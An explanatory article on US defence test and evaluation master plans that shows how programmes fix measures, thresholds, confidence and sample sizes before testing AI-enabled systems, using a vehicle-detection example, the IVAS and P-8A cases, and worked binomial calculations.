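# Test and Evaluation Master Plans: Fixing Metrics and Thresholds Before Testing AI Systems

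## What a test and evaluation master plan is

A test and evaluation master plan (TEMP) is the approved document that sets out a defence programme's whole testing effort before testing starts. The programme's staff use it to state what they will measure, what results the system needs, how much testing they will do, what it will cost and which decisions the results will inform. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since 2025) requires a master plan for the systems it buys, including those that contain artificial intelligence. On some acquisition routes, the document is called a test and evaluation strategy.

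The master plan addresses a general weakness of testing, which is that a team that chooses its measures or pass mark after seeing the results can make almost any system look adequate. Suppose a model that finds vehicles in aerial photographs does well at noon and badly at dusk. Its developers can report the noon figure, leave out the pictures with tree cover, or decide afterwards that 70 per cent was good enough, all in good faith. A poor system can also look acceptable by chance. If it has one chance in ten of doing so on any single measure, and the team can pick from ten unrelated measures, the chance that it looks acceptable on at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Ad hoc testing has this weakness because people choose or change the measures, the amount of testing or the pass criteria while results come in, with no prior record.

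A measure is a defined quantity that a test estimates, such as the share of real vehicles that the model detects. The threshold is the minimum acceptable value of a measure, and the objective is the desired value. For example, a programme might set a detection threshold of 85 per cent and an objective of 95 per cent. Testers take these values from the programme's requirements documents, according to *Test and Evaluation Master Plan (TEMP)*, a reference page from the Defense Acquisition University.

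Engineers do developmental testing while they are still building the system, to find faults and check technical requirements. Operational testing puts the system in front of real users in realistic conditions to judge whether it works for its mission. The U.S. Code defines operational testing as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" that determines effectiveness and suitability. Effectiveness is how far representative users accomplish the mission with the system. Suitability is whether a unit can keep the system in use, given its reliability, maintenance needs, safety, and compatibility with other equipment. The vehicle-finding model might pass a developmental test on stored photographs and still fail operationally because its false alarms lead analysts on a night shift to stop trusting it. In *A Study of USAF Test and Evaluation Policy*, Kessler (1977) worried about engineers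 who pursue technical perfection and forget the soldier.

### Origins

Operational testing was an official concern by 1970, when the Blue Ribbon Defense Panel's *Report to the President and the Secretary of Defense* (1970) included a separate staff report on it. By the middle of the decade the armed services had their own operational test organisations, but GAO, the audit office of Congress, did not believe they were independent. Kessler, an Air Force officer who had helped to revise that service's test regulations, recounts that in 1975 the head of its test centre feared GAO would intervene and expected it to recommend a separate test organisation under the Secretary of Defense.

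The master plan already existed under its present name by 1977. Under a new draft directive that year, the Secretary's office would review each plan. Kessler thought this was hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's policy of leaving responsibility with the people who ran the programmes. The same draft required an independent agency to conduct any operational test that supported a production decision.

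Congress went further in 1983. GAO's testimony of 23 June that year, *Adequacy of DOD Operational Test and Evaluation* (1983), reported that the Pentagon was fielding major weapons "with little or no knowledge of their actual performance capabilities". Testers lacked aerial targets and simulators of enemy electronic warfare. Officials under pressure to field a system gave test results too little weight, and the data sheets sent to Congress left out results and known weaknesses. At a hearing the same day, Senator William Roth blamed incentives. In his statement, reprinted in Acquisition Talk's *Why weapon systems are inadequately tested* (2019), he said that contractors want to reach production as fast as possible, as do the military and civilian staff whose reputations depend on the programme. He did not object to speed as long as somebody independent checked what the weapon could do.

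The law passed in September 1983 and the new office opened that November, according to an early Department of Defense report on its work. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation heads the office, and the abbreviation DOT&E refers to both the official and the office. Senator David Pryor, who helped write the law, described the earlier arrangement as "students grading their own exams" when he spoke against an unsuccessful attempt in Congress to abolish the office (Pryor, 1995, *Operational Test and Evaluation*).

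Five years after the law, GAO's *Quality of DOD Operational Testing and Reporting* concluded that operational tests under the new office still tended to give more favourable results than the weapons would achieve in combat. GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997) was more positive. It examined 13 weapon programmes and found that the office made realistic and thorough testing more likely, though its oversight could not guarantee that only proven systems went into full production. The evidence is modest because there were only 13 cases and no comparison group, and the auditors noted that they could not quantify any deterrent effect.

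### What the plan contains and who writes it

The Department of Defense's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024), DoD Manual 5000.100, sets the current rules, which took effect on 9 December 2024. It divides the plan into three parts.

The first part covers purpose, system and management. The drafters state which upcoming decisions the plan supports and whether the document is new or an update. They describe the mission, the users, the operating environment and the threats the system will face in testing, and must justify their choice of threats. They also describe the hardware and software, including any AI-enabled or autonomous capabilities, and identify the performance requirements. Finally, they list the members of the test team and describe the arrangements for collecting test data and controlling access to it.

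The second part describes the test programme. It opens with the integrated decision support key (IDSK), a table that links each programme decision to the evidence it depends on. The schedule that follows must leave engineers enough time to correct faults between tests, and analysts enough time after testing to report before the decision is due. For each test event, the drafters give the aim, the exact configuration of the system, the operators, the environmental conditions, the length or number of runs, and the sample size. Where appropriate, they add confidence and power, two statistics that describe how well the test separates adequate systems from inadequate ones. They may give "the process by which scope will be determined" instead of a number of runs, which is a large exception because the plan is meant to settle such details early. The part ends with the known limitations of the testing,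 a proposed remedy for each, and the extra resources each remedy would need.

The third part covers resources and budget: test articles, ranges, targets, instruments, simulations, the military units that will take part, and their cost by fiscal year. The auditors' 1983 complaint explains why this part is included, since a plan to test a jammer against enemy radar is of little use if nobody has paid for the simulated radar.

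Older master plans have a different layout, such as the four-part outline on the DAU page, which separates management and schedule from the test strategy. But under an earlier handbook, DOT&E's *TEMP Guidebook 3.1a*, reviewers judged a plan on its content, not its format.

The programme manager, who has an interest in the programme's success, is responsible for writing the plan. Under the Department of Defense manual, the manager must set up a working group that includes the testers, and the service's operational test agency contributes its own concept for the operational tests. DAU adds that the programme's chief developmental tester chairs the group, and that its members include users, engineers, intelligence staff and certifying authorities.

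The group starts work while the programme is still drafting its acquisition strategy, because an early version of the plan has to go out with the request for proposals. This timing matters for AI because the manual requires contracts that give testers access to records of the data used to train an algorithm, to the contractor's own evaluation data, and to a method and metrics for testing the AI components. If a programme forgets to ask for these before signing, its testers may be unable to check whether the test photographs were also used in training.

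DAU describes a master plan as the framework from which testers generate detailed plans. Those detailed plans contain the instructions for particular tests, and a table in the second part of the master plan shows who delivers and who approves each one. For the vehicle-finding model, the master plan might commit the programme to one operational test in the spring, with two units of analysts and 400 scenes. The detailed plan for that test would then specify which scenes each unit sees on which day, who records a miss, and what happens if the camera breaks.

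### How the plan varies by acquisition route

The Pentagon uses the same outline for all its acquisition routes, but the depth and timing vary. Major programmes have the fullest version. Their staff write a master plan for Milestone A, the first formal decision point, then update it and seek fresh approval at Milestone B, when full development begins, at Milestone C, when initial production begins, and for later decisions. Programmes on the rapid prototyping and rapid fielding route need an approved test strategy to enter. This strategy may form part of the acquisition strategy, and it centres on a demonstration in operational conditions. Rapid fielding has to reach production within six months, so testers concentrate on the differences between the tested prototype and the production version. For urgent needs, staff give only a top-level description of each type of test event and divide the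 testing between before and after deployment. Software programmes tie their tests to a succession of releases, starting with a minimum viable product, and their staff must explain how automated tools will adjust the decision table as requirements change. The software route is the closest fit for a machine-learning model that its developers retrain every few weeks, although it keeps the fewest elements of the plan fixed.

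### Whether the 2024 rules still apply

In July 2026, the Department of War's official list of manuals, *DoW Issuances*, showed no change to Manual 5000.100 or its December 2024 companions, one of which deals specifically with AI-enabled and autonomous systems. In August, DOT&E still cited the parent instruction, also dated December 2024, as a source of its authority.

However, the rules around the manual have changed. DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log* records that the Pentagon replaced its system for setting military requirements in January 2026, although the manual still calls for documents from the old one. In April the Pentagon amended the instruction that governs the acquisition routes. The Department of War also has a new companion manual, *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026). The 2026 text of the U.S. Code requires the director to conduct operational testing in a way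 that supports the objectives of the acquisition system. The wording doesn't make clear how far that duty will constrain an office that Congress set up as a check on the same system.

The office's capacity is a more immediate worry. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that a watchdog found weapons were reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls" after workforce cuts. By late August the office had also removed all its public reports from its website, and *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) describes a protest letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross. POGO, a watchdog group, keeps copies of the annual reports and the lists of programmes the office oversees.

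### The resemblance to pre-registration

A master plan resembles scientific pre-registration, in which researchers record their hypotheses, measures and analysis in a dated document before they see any results. Much of the plan's second part would be familiar to these researchers, including the measures, conditions, sample size and acknowledged limitations. The parent instruction, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), also requires operational testers who want to reuse data from joint developmental and operational events to set the criteria for accepting such data before they begin to collect it. Similarly, researchers who pre-register decide in advance which observations they will exclude.

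A master plan is also a negotiated document. The Department of Defense manual says it serves to "codify an agreement" between the programme manager and those with a stake in the testing. GAO reported in 1997 that service testers complained that DOT&E demanded more tests than their draft plans contained, while DOT&E wanted to resolve more unknowns before production than programme officials were willing to pay for. In one dispute, DOT&E insisted that testers measure whether a self-protection jammer made the F-14D fighter more survivable, and not just whether it was compatible with the aircraft's electronics. The change added 18 test flights and allowed the testers to address that critical question. The sample sizes and measures in a master plan therefore reflect what the parties could agree to fund as well as what a statistician would recommend.

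Unlike a pre-registration, the plan is tied to funding and to a decision. Operational testing cannot start until the responsible authority has approved the plan, including its projected funding, and the results inform the decision whether to build or field a system. A researcher can usually still publish when a hypothesis fails, but a programme that misses a threshold may lose its production money, so its staff have a stronger motive to get the threshold lowered.

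The working group revises the master plan at each new phase and after any major change in funding or capability, and it must use all the available data when it does. The people who rewrite the measures for the next phase have therefore already seen how the system performed in the last one. That would be a serious breach in a pre-registered experiment, or at least a reason to label the new analysis exploratory. It is hard to avoid in a development programme, because the system tested in year four differs from the one the drafters described in year one. Unlike ad hoc testing, a revised master plan leaves a record of what changed. Each version needs approval, and for digital plans the manual requires a system that lets the main parties trace every change. If a detection threshold fell from 85 to 75 per cent between two milestones, an official with both versions could see the change and ask who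 agreed to it. Few people outside the Pentagon could do the same, because most master plans for AI programmes are not public.

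## From a mission need to a measure, a threshold and a decision

A threshold usually begins outside the test team, with something a military unit cannot do. Suppose hostile vehicles keep surprising soldiers at a remote position because the soldiers' drones send back more video than analysts can watch. That shortfall is the mission need. The operational question is then whether analysts using a vehicle-finding model can report approaching vehicles early enough for the commander to act. To answer it, testers need a measure, a threshold and an objective for that measure, and a source of data. They also need to know which decision depends on the answer. A mistake early in this chain is hard to repair, because testers learn little about the mission from even a careful test of the wrong measure.

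### Where thresholds come from

The Department of Defense manual on master plans lists the documents behind each step. A statement of needs or a concept of operations describes what troops lack and how they would use the proposed system. A requirements document then specifies the capabilities and groups them, from most to least important, into key performance parameters, key system attributes and additional attributes. The acquisition programme baseline records the threshold and objective values for performance, alongside those for cost and schedule. In a major programme, the milestone decision authority (the official who decides whether the programme enters its next phase) approves this baseline at Milestone B.

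The people who draft the master plan collect these values and tie them to tests. The manual tells them to identify the performance requirements "as determined by the user" and to cite the documents that contain them. A tester who thinks a detection threshold of 0.90 is too low therefore can't just write 0.95 into the plan. The tester needs to object earlier, while others are still writing the requirements document, and the manual describes the testers' contribution at that stage as critical. Testers have more freedom with measures that aren't tied to a formal requirement. The manual calls for the plan to include measures of mission performance, which may go well beyond the key performance parameters.

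Another document estimates how often troops will use the system in each of its modes and conditions. This estimate matters a lot for a detection model because the same model can score very differently on an empty desert road than in a busy town.

### How the decision table connects them

The integrated decision support key (IDSK) sets out the chain from mission need to decision in one table. For each decision, the drafters list the measures, the criteria that the system must meet before the programme proceeds, and the test events and simulations that will supply the data. The data can concern a single component, the complete system, or several systems working together.

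The standard of evidence rises as the programme advances. Testers give only a preliminary evaluation for an early decision, and at Milestone A the table mainly covers whether the technology is mature enough. By Milestone B it must show how the programme will demonstrate that the system can achieve its key performance parameters. Before full production or fielding, testers must determine whether the system is effective and suitable, and they update that judgement for later releases. A good score on stored video might therefore justify further development but not a purchase.

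For the vehicle-finding model, part of the table could look like this. All the numbers are inventions.

| Operational question | Measure | Threshold | Objective | Data source | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model find vehicles? | Recall: share of ten-second clips containing a vehicle that the model flags | At least 0.90 | At least 0.95 | Independent test dataset of drone video | Begin operational testing |
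| Can analysts tolerate its mistakes? | False alarms per hour of video from one drone | At most 4 | At most 1 | Recordings of complete flights | Begin operational testing |
| Do analysts make the right call in time? | Share of approaching vehicles that analysts correctly report within two minutes | At least 0.80 | At least 0.90 | Operational test with soldiers on normal shifts | Field the system |

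An independent test dataset is one that testers withhold from the developer and that shares no items with the data used to train, tune or routinely check the model. The second row uses complete flights because a collection of interesting clips would leave out the long stretches of empty road where a model can raise false alarms. The third row measures what the soldiers at the remote position need. A model could meet the other two thresholds and still miss this one, for instance if its alerts appear on a screen that analysts rarely check.

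The drafters have to define the measures precisely enough that two testers would get the same number. For example, a truck that stays in view for 30 seconds might appear in three clips. If the model flags only the last clip, its recall is one third when testers count clips and 100 per cent when they count vehicles. Either count may be reasonable, but a programme that leaves the choice open until the results arrive can pick whichever gives the higher recall.

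The drafters also need to plan for mixed results. Suppose the model reaches a recall of 0.96, above its objective, but raises five false alarms an hour and misses that threshold. The manual requires criteria for each decision but no rule for a case like this. The drafters can add a decision rule, which states before testing which results lead to which decision. Their rule might say that the model enters operational testing only if it meets both thresholds. They would calculate separately how many clips they need to show that recall is at least 0.90.

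### Accuracy, precision and recall

Each time a model says whether a clip contains a vehicle, there are four possible outcomes. A true positive (TP) is a clip with a vehicle that the model flags, and a false negative (FN) is one that it misses. A false positive (FP) is a false alarm on an empty clip, and a true negative (TN) is an empty clip that the model correctly leaves alone. The companion manual on AI, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), names three metrics that testers calculate from these counts:

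- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN), the share of all answers that are correct.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alarms that are genuine.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of real targets that the model finds.

Accuracy is the most familiar of the three measures and often the least useful, because targets are usually rare. Suppose testers run a model on 10,000 clips, or about 28 hours of video, and only 50 of the clips contain a vehicle. A model that never raises an alarm misses all 50 vehicle clips but is right about the 9,950 empty ones, so its accuracy is 99.5 per cent.

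A working detector might flag 46 of the 50 vehicle clips and raise a false alarm on 2 per cent of the empty ones. Its accuracy is lower than that of the useless model. The same detector also looks quite different if the developer tests it on a balanced set, in which half of the 10,000 clips contain a vehicle:

| Model and test data | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
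| Never raises an alarm, 50 vehicle clips | 99.5% | Undefined | 0% | 0 |
| Working detector, 50 vehicle clips | 98.0% | 18.8% | 92% | 7.2 |
| Working detector, 5,000 vehicle clips | 95.0% | 97.9% | 92% | 3.6 |

On the balanced set, the detector meets the thresholds for recall and false alarms, and nearly every alarm is genuine. On the realistic footage, more than four alarms in five are false, and the detector exceeds the limit of four false alarms an hour. The model is the same in both tests, but the balanced set has fewer empty clips and so fewer chances for a false alarm. At the realistic rate, an analyst watching four drones would get a false alarm roughly every two minutes. The plan therefore has to fix the mix of scenes along with the threshold, since a programme could otherwise pass by choosing easier footage.

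The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) shows how accuracy can mislead when events are rare. Its example is a model that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack, which would be "99.99999 percent accurate but useless for its intended purpose". The guidebook also warns against relying only on precision and recall, because neither formula counts true negatives. If correctly declaring an empty road clear matters to the mission, perhaps because a convoy is waiting to use it, testers also need a measure that counts true negatives.

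### What a plan for an AI system must contain

The Department of Defense manual on AI adds eleven items to the ordinary contents of a master plan:

1. The plan must draw on two risk assessments, one of which sets how much independent testing the system needs. The other examines threats to the mission.
2. It must include data cards, short documents that explain how staff collect, process, use and secure the data.
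3. It must describe how the programme will build and maintain its test dataset and its independent test dataset.
4. It must include model cards, which tell readers what each model can do, where it falls short and how well it performs.
5. It must include metrics "such as accuracy, precision, and recall", and explain how staff will derive others to suit the mission.
6. It must cover the simulations that testers will use, especially for rare or dangerous conditions, and how they will check that those simulations are sound.
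7. It must set out a strategy for evaluating how people and the system work together.
8. It must document and demonstrate alignment with the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, under which systems should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.
9. It must identify the metrics that testers will need to re-evaluate after fielding, as sensors, data and threats change.
10. It must contain a strategy for evaluating safety in critical functions that use AI.
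11. It must include a monitoring plan for spotting changes in the design or environment that may call for more testing.

Many systems contain several models, and the plan has to consider each model and their combined results. The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as the vehicle detector does. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature.

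The manual contains no numerical pass marks. It names recall as a metric but doesn't say whether 0.70 or 0.99 is enough, leaving the required performance to the requirements process. It also gives no figures for the adequacy of the test itself. It expects operational testers to define those criteria, such as how far the test data differ from the training data and how closely they match the real environment.

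A single threshold for all military AI would be arbitrary, because a recall of 0.90 might be excellent for counting lorries and disastrous for finding mines. But without one, a plan can contain all eleven items and still set a weak threshold, or one for the wrong measure.

The manual gives more detail on measures of human performance. When testers examine how people and the system work together, they are to record how often the system does its assigned tasks correctly, how often it does something unintended, how quickly it responds and how much work it can handle. The manual also calls the first measure "accuracy", although the glossary defines accuracy as the share of a model's predictions that are correct. In a plan, "95 per cent accuracy" could mean either, so the drafters should say which.

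### What the testing guidebook adds

The February 2025 guidebook, which is advice for government test teams, is more useful than the manual for understanding how measures go wrong. Its main warning is that developers tend to deliver whatever the contract rewards. Its example is a detector that samples the air for chemical weapons. If the contractor earns its incentive for catching attacks, training will penalise missed attacks heavily and the detector will raise more false alarms, possibly until troops can't use it on a real mission. The Department of Defense advises testers to find out what the developers are trying to maximise and what the contractor has been promised, and to alert the programme manager if either conflicts with the mission.

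A combined score can hide the same problem. The F1 score, which is common in machine learning, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model with a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.60 has an F1 score of 0.74, and so does a model with those two figures reversed. The first misses four in ten vehicles, while the second misses only one in twenty, but two in five of its alerts are false. Soldiers who fear an ambush are unlikely to consider the two models equally good. The guidebook suggests that developers train several trial versions with different penalties for each kind of error, so that the programme can see how much precision it would lose by improving recall. Commanders may not want the version that looks best balanced on a graph.

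Averages also need scrutiny because they can hide a model's worst errors. Some machine-learning models change their answers sharply after a tiny change in the input, and their worst errors can occur well within ordinary conditions. Test designs that sample a few conditions and assume smooth behaviour between them can make such a model look more predictable than it is. The guidebook therefore calls for testers to characterise average and worst-case performance separately. For the vehicle detector, suppose nine in ten clips are filmed in daylight, where recall is 0.97, and the rest at dusk, where it is 0.40. Overall recall is about 0.91, which passes, although the model misses most vehicles at dusk. A separate threshold for dusk would catch this.

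The guidebook also questions requirements that compare a model with people. "Detects targets as well as humans" doesn't specify whether the model has to match an average person or the best one, or whether it must do so at its peak or all day. People also vary in ways that machines don't, which makes the comparison harder.

It advises the programme manager to consult the lead engineer and both the developmental and operational testers on the decision table, produce an early version and keep it up to date. The table should label each test activity as happening once, repeatedly or almost continuously. Developers of a machine-learning model often train several versions before they find a good one, so a schedule that allows for only one test of each component is likely to be wrong.

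Two months after the manual began to require plans to demonstrate alignment with the Pentagon's ethical principles, the guidebook stated that quantifiable metrics for them "are not well established." Drafters can turn parts of the principles into measures. For example, a requirement that people can shut down a misbehaving system could become a limit on how many seconds a tired operator takes to do it. It is much harder to write a measure of "equitable" for a model that detects trucks.

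The Department of Defense described the guidebook as a first release and left fuller treatment of generative AI for later. It also promised a separate volume on autonomy, and published the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) in September.

### IVAS: a measure without a threshold

Few AI plans are public, so the best-documented failures come from audits and test reports on other equipment. One concerns the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), a goggle that overlays tactical information on a soldier's view. The Army developed it through rapid prototyping, with frequent trials by soldiers, and treated their acceptance of the headset as a core metric of the programme's success. After a major trial in April 2021, soldiers answered survey questions about topics such as mobility, protection and situational awareness, and about whether they would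 recommend the headset.

The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System* (2022) found that programme officials had never defined a minimum level of acceptance. Army Futures Command took acceptance to mean "a Soldier doing their job better and quicker using IVAS". The deputy programme manager pointed to the product description, but the auditors found no measurement of acceptance there. Engineers used the survey answers to improve the headset, which is a proper use of testing during development. However, without a defined minimum, officials could not use the answers to judge whether the headset was good enough to buy. The auditors warned that the Army could waste up to $21.88 billion on equipment that soldiers might not want to use.

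The Army objected through its acquisition chief, who said the $21.88 billion figure was misleading because it was a ten-year ceiling that included possible foreign sales. He also argued that acceptance is hard to measure objectively, since fatigue, weather and familiarity with the old equipment all affect it. He noted that soldiers had at first been reluctant to accept night-vision goggles, machine guns and motor transport in place of horses. He added that a general Army rule might make programmes less adaptable.

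The auditors replied that they wanted each programme to set its own thresholds and objectives, not a single level for the whole Army, so the disagreement was narrower than it sounded.

The Army's historical examples show that a low score can reflect unfamiliarity. That is a reason to survey soldiers after proper training and compare the headset with their current equipment on the same tasks, but it doesn't explain why a programme built around acceptance had no pass mark for it. The Army and the auditors had not settled any of the three recommendations when the audit came out. The public version blacks out the soldiers' answers, so outsiders can't tell whether the headset would have failed a reasonable threshold.

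### P-8A: thresholds that missed the mission

The P-8A Poseidon, a Navy patrol aircraft based on a Boeing airliner, had the opposite problem. It had formal thresholds, and its main job was to find and sink submarines. In DOT&E's annual report for fiscal year 2013, its director, Michael Gilmore, called the requirements "necessary, but not nearly sufficient". He wrote that the aircraft could meet every threshold in its key performance parameters and key system attributes and still have serious shortfalls in its missions. In an extreme case, the contractor could comply by delivering a reliable aircraft that had radios and self-protection equipment and carried weapons and sonobuoys (floating devices that listen for submarines) over the specified distance, even if the aircraft could not find a submarine.

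The extreme case was hypothetical, but the operational test of September 2012 to March 2013 found real shortfalls. Australian Aviation quotes Gilmore's conclusion that the aircraft was "not effective" for surveillance and reconnaissance or for searching wide areas for submarines. Testers found problems with the radar, sensor integration and data transfer. But the aircraft's flight performance met or exceeded operational requirements, according to DOT&E's *P-8A Poseidon Multi-Mission Maritime Aircraft*.

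Others judged the aircraft by its formal parameters. The Department of Defense's *P-8A December 31, 2012 SAR* (2013), an official progress report on the programme, described it as on track to meet all of them. *Top Weapons Buyer Disputes P-8 Testing Woes* (2014) reports that Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, flew on an eight-hour mission and said that the P-8A was exceeding its parameters "by a wide margin". Harris may well have been right about the parameters, but Gilmore's complaint was that they left out the aircraft's ability to do its job.

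Besides the problems with the formal parameters, the Navy chose not to apply some relevant requirements it did have. A year earlier, DOT&E had reported that the Navy waived the aircraft's wide-area acoustic search requirements for the initial operational test. In fiscal year 2018, DOT&E found that an upgrade had added effective new capabilities, but that sensor shortfalls still limited surveillance and reconnaissance.

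The vehicle-finding model would have the same problem as the P-8A if its table had only the row for recall. The developer could meet the recall threshold, get paid and deliver a model that left the soldiers no safer. The row on analysts' decisions guards against this if it has its own threshold and nobody waives it.

### Revising measures as testers learn

Josh Wallin's *Safe and Effective* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, recommends that programme offices revise the key metrics as they learn, rather than settle every measure at the start. To do this, they should talk to testers and operators early and continually. AI developers in industry already work this way. Wallin's main reason is that technical measures of a model may not track how well the system performs in operations, and staff may discover the gap only when soldiers start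 to use it. Ideas about the mission can also change while the system is in development.

The Department of Defense guidebook supports part of this argument. It warns that specifying evaluation criteria too early, for example in a request for proposals, can interfere with the repeated cycles of training and testing that machine learning needs. It also says that once testers understand an AI system better, the programme may be able to accept a result below one threshold if another measure exceeds its objective and the mission still succeeds.

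Such a trade can be sensible. If the vehicle detector has a recall of 0.88 but raises only one false alarm every two hours, analysts may trust it more and catch more vehicles than they would with a detector that just meets both thresholds. But programme staff can nearly always find some measure on which their system did well. If they propose the trade after seeing the operational test results, they are again setting the threshold to fit the system's performance.

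A programme can revise its plan and still be committed to it if it records the change before the deciding test. In the example, staff might notice the pattern during developmental testing in March. In April they could amend the plan to accept a recall as low as 0.87 when false alarms stay below one an hour, leaving the threshold for analysts' decisions unchanged. The operational test in May would then be a fair test of the new rule, as long as it used new footage. Staff couldn't use the March footage to confirm the rule because they would have based the rule on it.

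Existing guidance allows a programme to commit in advance to how it will make a change, even when it can't yet know the details. A list of recommended practices from CNAS (2024) includes test requirements from the beginning of design, and also describes testing as a continual process. The Department of Defense manual on AI says that the independent test dataset is expected to grow over time, but that requirements and test planning documents should define that growth.

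A dated record does not stop a programme from lowering a threshold in April because the March results were poor. It also works only if everyone knows which test the fielding decision will be based on. A team that releases a new model every few weeks may use each test both to improve the next version and to justify fielding the current one, so its plan needs to name the release and the test that will be used for the decision.

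## How much testing a threshold requires

Suppose testers show the vehicle-finding model 20 clips that each contain a vehicle, and pass it if it flags at least 18 of them, or 90 per cent. A model whose true recall is only 0.80 would pass about one time in five. A model with a recall of 0.95, which meets the objective, would fail about one time in thirteen. Twenty clips are therefore too few to enforce the threshold of 0.90.

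Figures for confidence and power would expose this weakness. Confidence is one minus the chance of passing a system that only just fails the requirement. Power is the chance of passing a system that exceeds the requirement by a stated margin. If confidence is low, soldiers may receive a poor model. Low power makes it more likely that the test will reject a developer's good model, leaving soldiers without it.

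The Department of Defense manual on master plans calls for both where appropriate, along with a sample size, but sets no minimum for any of the three. A plan must include enough detail to justify the amount of testing and secure the resources, although drafters may say less about distant events. The manual also asks for "response variables (e.g., factors and levels)", which confuses responses with factors. A useful plan lists both the responses, which are what testers measure, such as whether the model flags a clip, and the factors, which are the conditions they vary, such as the light.

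A briefing on test design by IDA (2014), a research institute that advises the Pentagon, presented power and confidence as a way to answer "how much testing is enough?" Decision makers can use them to weigh the resources a test needs against the certainty it provides. DOT&E's *Best Practices and Statistical Measures of Merit for Assessing Test Designs* (2013) rejects any single method for all tests but keeps power and confidence as the main tools.

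### Tests that allow no failures

The simplest plan passes a system only if it succeeds in every trial. If the system succeeds with probability R and the trials are independent, its chance of n successes in a row is Rⁿ. For confidence C, a system that only just reaches R must have no more than a 1 − C chance of passing:

Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(R) ≤ ln(1 − C). Since ln(R) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

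n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(R), rounded up

To show a success probability of 0.90 with 80 per cent confidence, testers need ln(0.20) / ln(0.90) = 15.3, so 16 trials without a failure. To show 0.99 with 95 per cent confidence, they need ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1, so 299. At 95 per cent confidence, testers can approximate the number of trials by dividing three by the failure rate the programme will tolerate. A tolerated rate of one failure in 1,000 therefore requires about 3,000 trials without a failure. The same arithmetic applies to rare misconduct by general-purpose models.

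Zero-failure tests need few trials for the confidence they give, but they often reject good systems. A system that succeeds 95 per cent of the time has only a 44 per cent chance of passing the 16-trial test. The 299-trial test would reject a system that fails once in 1,000 trials about one time in four, even though that failure rate is a tenth of what the requirement allows.

### Telling a recall of 0.90 from 0.95

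Testers can raise the power by allowing some misses and using more clips. For a threshold p₀ and an objective p₁, the usual approximation is:

n ≈ [(z_C √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_P √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

z_C and z_P are the points on the standard normal curve for the chosen confidence and power. They are 1.282 for 90 per cent confidence and 0.842 for 80 per cent power. With a threshold of 0.90 and an objective of 0.95, the formula gives 129.0, or about 130 independent vehicle clips.

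An exact plan comes from the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each possible number of misses. For each number of allowed misses, testers find the fewest clips at which a model with a recall of 0.90 has no more than a 10 per cent chance of passing. They then check how often a model with a recall of 0.95 would pass. Some of the resulting plans are:

| Vehicle clips | Misses allowed | Confidence | Power at a recall of 0.95 |
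|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0 | 90% | 32% |
| 38 | 1 | 90% | 43% |
| 65 | 3 | 90% | 59% |
| 128 | 8 | 90% | 81% |

All four plans give the same confidence, so a master plan that states only the confidence doesn't show which one will be used. The smallest plan that reaches 80 per cent power uses 128 clips and requires the model to flag at least 120.

That pass mark is 93.75 per cent, well above the 90 per cent threshold, because a model can score well by luck. If the programme passed any model that flagged at least 90 per cent of the 128 clips, a model with a true recall of exactly 0.90 would pass 48 per cent of the time. A model that flags 118 clips has a measured recall of 0.92 but fails, because that result is too low to establish with the planned confidence that its true recall is above 0.90. The drafters should write the pass mark into the plan next to the threshold. Otherwise someone is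 likely to argue after the test that a model with a measured recall of 0.92 should pass.

The footage is also hard to get. If 50 in every 10,000 clips contain a vehicle, as in the earlier example, collecting 128 vehicle clips takes about 71 hours of drone video.

Most of the cost comes from the gap between threshold and objective. With the threshold at 0.90, and the same confidence and power, the approximation gives:

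| Objective | Gap | Independent vehicle clips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.07 | About 60 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | About 130 |
| 0.93 | 0.03 | About 400 |
| 0.92 | 0.02 | About 940 |
| 0.91 | 0.01 | About 3,900 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of clips needed. Raising confidence to 95 per cent and power to 90 per cent has a smaller effect, increasing the 0.95 case from about 130 clips to 240.

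A programme short of money could raise the objective to 0.97 and test on about half as many clips, but the test would then have the promised power only for models that good. The 65-clip plan passes a model with a recall of 0.97 about 87 per cent of the time, but one with a recall of 0.95 only 59 per cent of the time. If soldiers would be glad to have the 0.95 model, the saving is not worth the roughly 41 per cent chance of rejecting it.

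The false-alarm threshold is much easier to test because the gap between four an hour and one an hour is wide. If false alarms occur independently and at a steady rate, a test that allows no more than two in 80 minutes of video gives 90 per cent confidence and 85 per cent power. In practice a model may raise most of its false alarms over one farmyard, so 80 minutes of video over a single road would be weak evidence.

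### Repeated tests and early stopping

These error rates assume one test with one pass mark. Suppose an inadequate model has a 5 per cent chance of passing, and the programme tests it ten times on fresh footage. The chance that it passes at least once is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. If the programme reports only the successful attempt, readers will see a test with 95 per cent confidence and have no reason to doubt it.

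Engineers usually change the model between attempts, so a late pass may be deserved, but the result alone can't show whether they fixed the fault or got lucky. Specifying one deciding test in the plan keeps the risk of passing an inadequate model at 5 per cent. If the drafters expect up to ten attempts, they can divide the 5 per cent equally across the attempts, so that an inadequate model has a 0.5 per cent chance of passing each time. For the recall test at 80 per cent power, this roughly doubles the sample for each attempt, from about 180 clips to 370.

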